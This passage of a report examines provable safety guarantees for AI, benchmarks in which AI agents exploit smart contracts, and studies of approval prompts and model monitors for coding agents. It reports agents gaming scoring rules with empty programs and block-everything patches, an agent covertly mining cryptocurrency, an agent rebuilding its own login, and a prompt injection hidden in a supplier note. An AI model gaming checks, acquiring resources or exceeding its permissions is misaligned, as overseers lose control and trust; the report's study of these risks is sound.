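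They base the claim that an unprovable system has a flaw on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel and on the fact that computers have a finite number of states. For a fully described computer, the claim is true in principle, because checking every state the computer can reach would produce either a violation or a proof. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, far too many to search, so a safe program may lack a proof because nobody has found one. Demanding proofs is still a reasonable precaution, but machines that demand them will refuse some safe actions.

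### Provable contracts and meta-contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro would build these checks into "provable contracts", which they present as a generalisation of smart contracts. A provable contract would control a physical device instead of assets on a blockchain, and secure hardware would check that each action complied with a formal specification before the device carried it out. The hardware would make a breach impossible, whereas a court can punish someone for breaking an ordinary contract after the fact.

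One of their examples is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to create and release a virus. The group would have to get past provable contracts governing the AI that designs biological molecules, the chips it runs on, the machines that make DNA and the drones that might spread the virus. In simpler examples, a program could have an expiry date, or a chip could need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that whoever issued the tokens could shut down an AI system by withholding them.

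A meta-contract would govern how people may create or change other contracts. It could set the vote needed to update a contract, or require every contract to obey local laws. At the highest level, it might express basic human values.

Some arrangement of this kind is necessary, because a contract that nobody can change keeps its mistakes. But a voting procedure is also a coded rule, and an attacker took Beanstalk's deposits through an emergency vote that followed its rule exactly. Someone must also decide how the highest meta-contract can change. If nobody can change it, any error in its statement of human values is permanent, and Carlson's definition of morality shows how easily such errors arise. If it can change, attackers will concentrate on the person or procedure that controls the changes.

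### What exactly would be proved

A proof could cover the gate around an agent, an action the agent proposes, or the AI model itself. Engineers have made much more progress on some of these than on others.

A proof about the gate shows that it applies its rule to every action and that the agent cannot bypass it. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on verification, describes an encouraging precedent in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). HACMS, a US defence project that ran from 2012 to 2017, built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter. Experts tried to break into the software and failed. An agent's gate would need the same resistance to attack, although the HACMS software wasn't guarding an AI agent.

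A proof about an action shows that its effects will be acceptable, given a description of how the world works. This is practical when the effects stay inside a computer, because the description is then the exact rules of a programming language. On Sui, for example, a borrow checker inspects contracts before they run. For a machine that makes DNA, the description would have to include a good deal of human biology.

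A proof about the AI model would show that its neural network behaves well whatever the input. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers this hopeless for now, because even a small model has a few billion parameters, which is "wildly larger" than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that treats a model's parameters as exact may not apply to the model that runs. In the most common format, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1.

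Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree. They expect that the powerful systems people eventually verify will generally not be neural networks. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what it learned into ordinary code that people can verify by proof.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

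Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a storeroom for medicines, which must stay within 2°C of 20°C. Let d be the difference from 20°C at one reading and d′ the difference a minute later. The controller removes half the difference each minute, while draughts and sunshine change the temperature by an amount w of at most 0.5°C in either direction. The world model is then

d′ = d/2 + w, with |w| ≤ 0.5.

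The specification is |d| ≤ 2 at every reading. If |d| ≤ 2 now, then |d′| is at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is within the limit. A room that starts in the permitted range therefore never leaves it.

Now someone props the door open in January, and the cold air lowers the temperature by 3°C in a minute. A room at 18°C falls to 16°C. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a room with the door shut.

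Dalrymple and colleagues recommend cautious world models. If this one allowed for changes of 3°C, the same controller could guarantee only that the room stays within 6°C of the target, between 14°C and 26°C. That guarantee would hold with the door open, but it would be no use for storing the medicines. The engineers would need a better heater or a lock on the door.

The framework also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The more actions an agent takes, the lower the limit for each action has to be. If each action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could have up to a 36.5% chance of causing harm within a year.

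Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can give this kind of assurance. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues point to civil engineering as a better model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders could measure how steel behaves, and few had to worry about an intelligent opponent looking for weaknesses.

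Another of their examples also counts against their own approach. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely and then do worse because other drivers have learned to drive more aggressively around it. A world model based on the earlier traffic would be out of date for the same reason.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. Dalrymple launched it in 2024 with a plan to build "gatekeepers", which would let AI work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials only under mathematical guarantees. Successful demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

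The plan has since changed a great deal. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that it would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical equipment. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely".

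The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme gives a further reason. The original plan assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper can't restrain a model that people can run without it. Tegmark and Omohundro would address this by requiring every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the checks, which would take at least as much international agreement.

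The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann's call for proposals set out a plan for eight-week cycles, in each of which an independent team would attack what the researchers had built. In *ARIA*, a notice for a further funding round in autumn 2026, Innovate UK Business Connect asks applicants to state which threats and assumptions their proofs cover. The programme ends in late 2027.

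ARIA says it made this move from physical equipment to software because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. Its earlier physical projects are continuing, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how the chain works. The move is therefore weak evidence for critics who say that the physical world is too hard to model, although it also means that the programme will probably produce less evidence against them.

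### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules for a prover to reason from. Even with such rules, getting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very difficult. Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed these limits, since engineers have understood them for decades.

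Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing library, makes a similar point about the proposal that DNA machines should prove their products safe for humans. Such proofs would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it as one method among several, but thinks that anyone using a world model still has to show that it matches reality, and might do better to list the threats and ask directly why each would or wouldn't cause harm.

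In a comment replying to Dickson's post, Omohundro answers the common objection that no method can verify all software by saying that "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". Omohundro also expected that AI able to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026 would "open the floodgates" to applications in safety.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, though only 27% in another. This largely answers the complaint that proofs take too much work, but not Dickson's objection, because a better prover can't supply missing facts, whether about biology or, for the heating engineers, about someone opening the door.

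Tegmark and Omohundro reply that useful work can start with targets that are easy to specify, especially in computer security. Their example is the rule that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A proof that a system follows this rule would be valuable, but even this rule leaves gaps. At Binance, the attackers took over several engineers' computers, and one of them held a genuine pass for installing software. That pass would have counted as a valid credential under the rule.

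Hatfield-Dodds's objection overlooks one advantage of writing down a world model, which is that engineers have to state their assumptions and other people can then question them. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, so the programme funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and awkward cases. A reviewer who reads the assumption "the door stays shut" once may do more good than one who approves every change to the heating, but only if the reviewer notices the line and knows something about storerooms.

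Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. One of Young's results is that even simplified forms of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But this doesn't show that the useful cases are hard. Checking whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-complete, and Tegmark and Omohundro note that existing software does it very well on practical problems.

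Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can avoid risky AI by using AI only to write verified tools. Ordinary software will often perform worse than machine learning, and someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance once AI has translated a network's skills into code, but they present that translation as a goal for research. The objection about turning tools into agents is weaker against a gate, because an agent built from a tool would still have to go through it.

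### How the premises fare against the smart contract record

Smart contracts support the premise that no agent can do what is provably impossible. Every program in the four failures from The DAO to Truebit ran as written, but people lost billions of dollars. A proof rules out only what its specification describes, and only while its assumptions hold. For instance, Tornado Cash's contracts cannot change, but researchers no longer trust the cryptography underneath them.

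Checking a specification takes more effort than checking a proof, which Tegmark and Omohundro rightly say is easy. Compound's voters unanimously approved a change with an expensive bug, and nearly a tenth of the specifications in two research collections were defective. If proofs become easier to produce, checking specifications could become harder, since people may have many more to approve and may read each one less carefully.

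Smart contract failures also support the fear that someone will eventually find a flaw that nobody has ruled out. Truebit's flaw existed for almost five years before someone found it, and Balancer's for more than two. But MakerDAO had verified its core contracts and its auctions still gave away ether, so a proof does not guarantee that a system is free of such flaws.

One objection to making machines demand a proof before acting is that the proof may rely on wrong information about the outside world. A smart contract has exact rules and a complete record of its own balances, yet MakerDAO's software still acted on late prices. A physical device depends on sensors for nearly all its information. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that an attacker could alter a camera's picture, and suggest comparing several sensors. This helps only if the sensors fail independently. Comparing two thermometers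 above the same radiator, for example, would not reveal that both read too high for the room.

Refusing to act is also riskier in the physical world than on a blockchain, which can cancel a transaction as if it had never happened. A drone that refuses its next command is still in the air. Tegmark and Omohundro want some hardware to erase its keys or disable itself if it detects tampering, and they acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this to make the hardware unusable.

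Modelling people accurately is at least as hard as getting sensor data that can be trusted. The designers of MakerDAO and Terra both misjudged how people would trade one kind of asset, which is a fairly narrow question. A proof that an AI agent's messages will never manipulate anyone would need a far broader model of human behaviour.

### Whether simple prohibitions escape the problem

Smart contracts failed even in an easier setting, so rules about physical outcomes will probably be harder to get right. Rules about a machine's own behaviour require much less knowledge of the world. The table compares some possible rules, several based on Tegmark and Omohundro's examples.

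| Prohibition | What the machine must know | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not run after 1 March | The date | Any harm before then |
| The drone does not take off outside the farm | Its position | Harm on the farm, or after take-off |
| The DNA machine makes nothing on a banned list | The order and the list | Anything harmful that nobody has listed |
| The DNA machine runs only if two people sign | Whose keys signed | Whatever those people sign by mistake |
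| The DNA machine makes nothing that could harm a person | Human biology | Nothing harmful, if the biology is right |

Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine enforces any of the first four rules, provided its clock, position sensor and keys are reliable. These rules mostly avoid the problem of modelling the world by leaving out most of what the people who write them care about. The two-signature rule is easy to prove because two people must answer the difficult question, and an AI might persuade or deceive them. This rule brings back the human approval that Tegmark and Omohundro distrust.

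A broad prohibition can still protect against dangers that nobody foresaw. A DNA machine that is switched off makes nothing harmful, whatever an attacker had planned, but nothing useful either. Broad prohibitions therefore suit actions that are rarely needed and disastrous if wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, where some actions fit this description well. An ordinary company could completely bar its AI agent from a few such actions, like deleting the backups or raising its own spending limit. But most of the agent's work consists of actions that are usually right and occasionally wrong, and a simple prohibition cannot block only the wrong ones.

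## Experiments: AI agents searching fixed rules for gaps

How hard a rule is to get around depends on who is trying. Researchers have measured how well AI agents find ways around rules by having them attack copies of smart contracts. Contracts suit these tests because a program can score each attack by counting the money the agent takes.

### Past attacks in simulation

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The AI company Anthropic and the research training programme MATS supported the project. For each contract, the researchers copied the blockchain onto an isolated computer and gave an agent the contract's source code, some tools and an hour. The agent succeeded if it ended with a gain of at least 0.1 of a coin, a threshold meant to exclude trivial trading profits. The researchers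 left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceived staff, so the set contains nothing like the Bybit theft.

Ten models had eight attempts at exploiting each of 405 contracts. Together they exploited 207 of them (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money. But the models may have read about many of these attacks during training.

Contracts attacked after a model's training data ended are a fairer test. The three best models together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, in attacks worth at most $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum, so the number of successes is probably the better measure. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after June 1, 2025, whereas agents a year earlier had managed 2%.

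### A search for new flaws

The researchers also tested the agents on contracts with no reported flaws. From 9.4 million contracts released on one blockchain over six months, they kept the 2,849 that issued a recently traded token, had published their source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Two agents examined each contract once in simulation, and both found the same two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The whole search cost $3,476 with the GPT-5 agent, leaving a profit of $218.

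Both flaws were gaps in a rule. In one contract, a function meant only to calculate a reward could also change the balance of whoever called it. In the other, the code did not check who was collecting certain fees if nobody had named a recipient. The researchers could not find a way to contact the second contract's developer, and four days after the agent found the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

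A profit of $218 is tiny, but the cost per contract matters more. Let c be the cost of examining one contract, p the chance of finding a usable flaw and V the amount a thief could take. Searching pays on average when

p × V > c.

Here a search cost $1.22 (c) and had a 2 in 2,849 chance of success (p), so searching paid if a flawed contract yielded more than $1,738. For a person whose search cost $1,000 and had the same chance of success, the threshold would be about $1.4 million. Many small contracts may have been safe only because a skilled person's search would have cost more than it was likely to yield. Xiao and colleagues found that the computation needed for a successful exploit had fallen by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the whole cost of a search fell that much, the threshold would drop to about $520.

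### EVMbench and its disputed flaws

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests AI agents in three modes (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). In detect mode, an agent reviews code and tries to list the serious flaws that human auditors found. In patch mode, it has to remove a flaw without breaking the contract. In exploit mode, it has to drain money from a contract on a private test blockchain.

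The Paypers reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% in exploit mode, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. The best scores in the other modes were 45.6% for detection and 41.5% for patching, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

EVMbench had 120 vulnerabilities at its release. OpenAI now lists 117 in its announcement, with exploit scores of 71.0% and 33.3%, but doesn't explain the change there. Exploit mode used only 24 vulnerabilities at release, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026).

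OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, objected that at least four of the listed flaws were not real. One was that a customer could cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the contract erased the order's owner after the first cancellation and then refused the second. Another relied on the kind of overflow that ruined Truebit, but the contract used a newer version of Solidity that blocks it.

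Removing the four errors from the list of 120 would change the best detection score only slightly, from 45.6% to between 43.7% and 47.2%, depending on how many of the four the agent had "found". But OpenZeppelin checked only part of the list, and a few points can reorder a ranking. OpenZeppelin's other objection, that most of the audits were public before the models' training ended, is probably more serious, because a high score may partly reflect memory of the audits.

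Peng and colleagues tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model they used. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases with a usable result, or 65%, so agents can evidently find flaws they have never read about. But when five agents each had six hours to exploit the flaw in each of the 22 incidents, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

The set-ups explain at least some of the difference between this result and SCONE-bench, where an older model succeeded on 13 of 20 recent contracts. Agents in SCONE-bench had eight attempts, a starting balance of a million coins and a tool for finding the best trades, while Peng and colleagues made their agents collect the facts and prepare the funds themselves. Zhou works for BlockSec, whose human experts would lose business to fully automatic audits. Still, the result shows how much an agent's score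 depends on the help it gets, and a determined attacker would supply that help.

### The models of 2026

By May 2026 these scores were out of date. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reran SCONE-bench with 12 contracts from attacks reported after January 1, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. Only one other model exploited Truebit, one of the 12. A perfect score means that this version of the test can no longer measure improvement.

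Human audits are a harder comparison, because the auditor has to find every serious flaw instead of one profitable flaw. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes an experiment at Dedaub, another auditing company. Dedaub had AI agents review the code from eight of its old audits without seeing the reports, which together listed 61 serious bugs. It ran the test in June 2026 and again in the autumn with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

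On the six audits of Solidity code, the share of known serious bugs that the typical agent found rose from 23% to 45% in those few months. One of the newer models, given a single short prompt, did better than June's systems, which divide the work into many steps. Across all eight audits, the agents together found 32 of the 61 bugs, including a much larger share of the worst ones.

| Severity of bug | Found by Dedaub's auditors | Also found by at least one agent |
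|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |

Mansouri says the medium-severity bugs that agents miss tend to involve business logic, accounting and the project's intended behavior. To find them, a reader has to know what the code is meant to do.

The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed, none of them critical. The two groups together therefore found 77, of which the people found 79% and the agents 62%. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives a rough total here. If the two searches were independent, the code contained about

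61 × 48 / 32 ≈ 92

serious bugs, and some 15 escaped everyone. The true number is probably higher, since a subtle bug is likely to escape both people and machines. Dedaub sells audits and has a reason to find that clients still need them, but it also published the 16 bugs its own staff had overlooked.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Researchers also have to write fixed rules for these experiments, because a program decides whether the agent has succeeded, and agents have found gaps in those rules too. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 541 real attacks. An early version gave an agent 0.3 of a point for any attack program that compiled, meaning it could be translated into runnable form. Agents collected the credit by submitting empty programs.

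The rule for scoring patches had a similar gap. It rewarded any patch that stopped the original attack, so agents submitted patches that blocked everyone, including honest customers. The researchers then replayed legitimate transactions and gave credit only if those still worked. Under the stricter rule, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but kept the contract usable in only 1.1%. Its patches resemble Schneider's monitor that blocks everything. Because such patches no longer earned credit, this agent may have been unable to write better ones. The empty programs are clearer evidence that agents pursue a reward in ways that defeat its purpose.

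ExploitGym shows a related problem outside finance. It tests agents on 898 old flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel and the engine inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret code that proves it got in. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview retrieved the code 226 times but used the intended flaw only 157 times. It got in some other way in the other 69 cases (31%). The older Claude Opus 4.6 got in some other way in 21 of 36 cases.

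The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw, but the secret code did not show which flaw it had used. They needed a second AI model to judge how each agent had got in. An agent that used a different flaw was not necessarily trying to cheat, and a thief wouldn't care which flaw worked.

Such a judge can also make mistakes. Peng and colleagues gave AI judges 120 incorrect audit reports, each opening with a claim that its findings were right. GPT-5 accepted four, and two newer models accepted one each. These error rates are low, but an agent that can submit unlimited reports needs only one acceptance.

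### From a simulation to a real theft

All the contracts in these tests except the 2,849 recent ones contain a known flaw, so a search is more likely to succeed than it would be in real life. The agents found a usable flaw in fewer than one in a thousand of the recent contracts, but nobody knows how many flaws they missed.

A simulated blockchain is also an easier target than a live one. No rival trader takes the profit first, as the Peraire-Bueno brothers did to the sandwich bots, and nobody pauses the contract halfway through. The dollar totals therefore measure what an agent could take if nobody else acted. Almost every attack in *CyberChainBench* also fits into a single transaction, so we can learn little from the results about slower methods such as taking control of a vote.

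The researchers told these agents to attack, which is the biggest difference from an ordinary AI agent, such as one that pays a firm's bills. Huang and colleagues even switched off the models' safety filters where they could, to measure ability alone. The tests show that an ordinary agent might be able to find a gap in its limits, especially if an attacker takes it over, but not how often it would look for one. Microsoft's agent, which rebuilt its own login to finish a task, is closer to an ordinary agent's situation.

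### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use the same agents. Xiao and colleagues released their benchmark partly so that developers could attack their own contracts first, and they argue that criminals already had a strong incentive to build such tools. Developers also have the advantage of going first, since they can run an agent before release for a few dollars, far less than almost any theft would cost. Agents can also help write proofs.

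It is less clear whether agents can repair what they find. The table gives the best EVMbench scores at release, which came from different agents, and the scores of the strongest agent in *CyberChainBench*.

| Test | Finding the flaw | Exploiting it | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | 45.6% | 72.2% | 41.5% |
| *CyberChainBench* | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

In EVMbench, agents struggled mostly with finding the flaw. The Decoder reports that the repair rate rose from 39% to 94% when agents were given hints about its location. Agents in *CyberChainBench* received the flaw's type, its location and a record of the attack, but the best one still repaired fewer than a quarter of the contracts. *CyberChainBench* checked each patch against real customers' past transactions, which is probably a stricter test than EVMbench's. The strongest agent stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but about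 half of those patches broke legitimate uses of the contract.

A theft is easier to define than a repair. An attacker's program only has to end with more money than it started with, and the agent can keep trying until it does. A repair has to stop every version of the attack while preserving every intended use of the contract, including uses nobody wrote down.

Many contracts cannot be repaired. Only 153 of the 541 in *CyberChainBench* used the usual upgrade mechanism. For the other 388, a defender who found the flaw first would have had to pause the contract or rescue the funds. Better agents therefore help developers of new contracts much more than users of old contracts that cannot be changed.

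### Agents that nobody can stop

The agents so far have searched existing contracts for gaps, but an agent could also release contracts of its own. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech imagine a person who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent creates a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme.

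They identify three dangers. The first, which they call autonomy, is that nobody may be able to remove the contract or return the victims' money. The scheme could keep attracting victims after the agent itself had been switched off. The second is anonymity. Blockchain accounts don't carry names, so investigators may not discover which agent wrote the contract, or even that an agent wrote it. The third is automaticity. A contract that pays out by itself lets strangers work for an agent without trusting it or knowing what it is, and some of that work could be criminal.

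The properties that make a coded rule reliable cause the trouble here, because they hold no matter who wrote the code. A company might want a payment limit that its agent can't alter, but an agent could also release a contract that the company can't alter.

The pyramid scheme is hypothetical, and the real incidents in the paper are less dramatic. One agent tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another lost $100,000 of ether to an attacker who secretly gave it a command. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to earn cryptocurrency without being asked. Only the Alibaba incident involves an agent acquiring resources on its own initiative, and none involves an agent releasing a harmful contract.

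Marino and Juels acknowledge that blockchains are easier to stop than they assume in their argument. The issuers of some currencies can freeze them, exchanges can refuse customers, and Ethereum's users once reversed a theft. Critics might also object that agents would only commit crimes that people already commit. Marino and Juels reply that agents make a difference because they can act in large numbers and tend to make mistakes or pursue goals their owners didn't choose.

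Among other measures, they propose putting kill switches in the contracts that agents release, and testing what agents can do on a blockchain before anyone gives them access. A kill switch would work only if the agent had to include it. A company could enforce that by letting its agent release contracts only from approved templates, a much simpler rule to check than "release nothing harmful".

### How evidence of safety ages

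A contract's years without an incident are stronger evidence that it is safe if people have searched it well for flaws. Suppose one contract in five has a subtle flaw, and each skilled person who looks for it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. If 500 people look and find nothing, the chance that the contract is flawed falls only from 20% to 13%. If instead a single agent that finds such flaws half the time searched the contract and found nothing, the chance would fall from 20% to 11%.

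Cheap agents therefore make a contract's past record weaker evidence of its safety, but they also make new evidence easier to get. Within months of the attack on Truebit's old contract, an AI agent could exploit a copy of the contract without having read about the attack. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months of May 2026. In their tests, Mythos Preview took full control of a browser engine through 21 of the 41 known flaws in ExploitBench, a similar benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

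If agents notice different things, one agent's failure to find gaps is weak evidence that there are none. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Echo had three models examine the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 came from a single model. Some may turn out to be harmless, but a firm that had used just one of the models would have missed many of the rest.

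The bill-paying firm could have several different agents attack a copy of its payment limits before relying on them. It would have to repeat the test when stronger models appear, even if nobody had changed the limits.

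## Tests of approval prompts and enforced limits on AI agents

Experiments with AI agents measure more directly how often people approve a harmful action when they have accurate information about it, which loss data cannot show. In the largest experiment, reviewers caught about one dangerous command in seven. Limits enforced by software stopped most of the harms they covered, but some also kept agents from finishing their work.

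### How users treat permission prompts

Most of the data on real use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

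A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules permit far more than they seem to, because they allow any program written in a language such as Python, and an agent can do almost anything with a Python program.

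Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

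This may be right, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction, which is different from stopping something harmful. An interruption also comes too late to stop an action that takes a second. And people who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what is in the script.

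### How many harmful actions reviewers catch

For its controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

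The testers had no files of their own to lose in the test environment, and people may be more careful on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change that makes its product more convenient. But the test commands were obviously dangerous, and dangerous commands in real use may be much harder to recognise.

Sometimes a reviewer can't recognise the harm from the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

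The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
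| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the outcome | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from linking the steps could be due to chance. Better screens also took longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 decisions would take more than nine hours, and few people would stay as attentive for that long.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven. Some of the seven were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed. The figure therefore measures how well people kept the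 agent to its task more than how well they prevented harm.

The catch rates in these studies range from 13.6% to 76%, probably in part because some reviewers saw bad requests more often than others. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and seven of the 18 in Yan's went too far, so reviewers had frequent reminders to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Harmful actions are also rare in ordinary work, so in this respect the lowest catch rate is probably closest to real use.

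### Rules that put off the decision

Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action.

The main reason seems to be that participants seldom made firm rules. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The people who had to approve everything accepted only 40% of the same actions. Perhaps participants who had set up rules felt they had already taken precautions, but the study doesn't establish why.

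The few firm rules did better than prompts. "Allow" and "never" together settled 46 overreaching actions and blocked 31 of them (67%), compared with 33% of those that went to a prompt. People who choose "never" may be more cautious, so the rules can't explain the whole difference. Software can enforce a rule only if someone commits to one, and most of these participants preferred to decide when prompted.

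### Letting another model review the actions

Claude Code's new default setting, auto mode, replaces most approval prompts with a separate AI model that checks the agent's actions before they happen. This model can block the agent, but it makes a judgement instead of applying a fixed rule. Microsoft's Mehta proposed a similar guard. To make the reviewing model harder to persuade, Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations.

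When Anthropic gave this model the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, the testers had stopped only six. Using both would therefore have blocked 943, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the model alone. If the model and the testers had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the model missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

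The model did slightly worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions by its own employees' agents that went beyond what the employee wanted, and the model missed 17% of them. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the model might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of critical systems with auto mode.

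In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own setting, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may have causes other than the approval setting.

### An instruction and a permission at Replit

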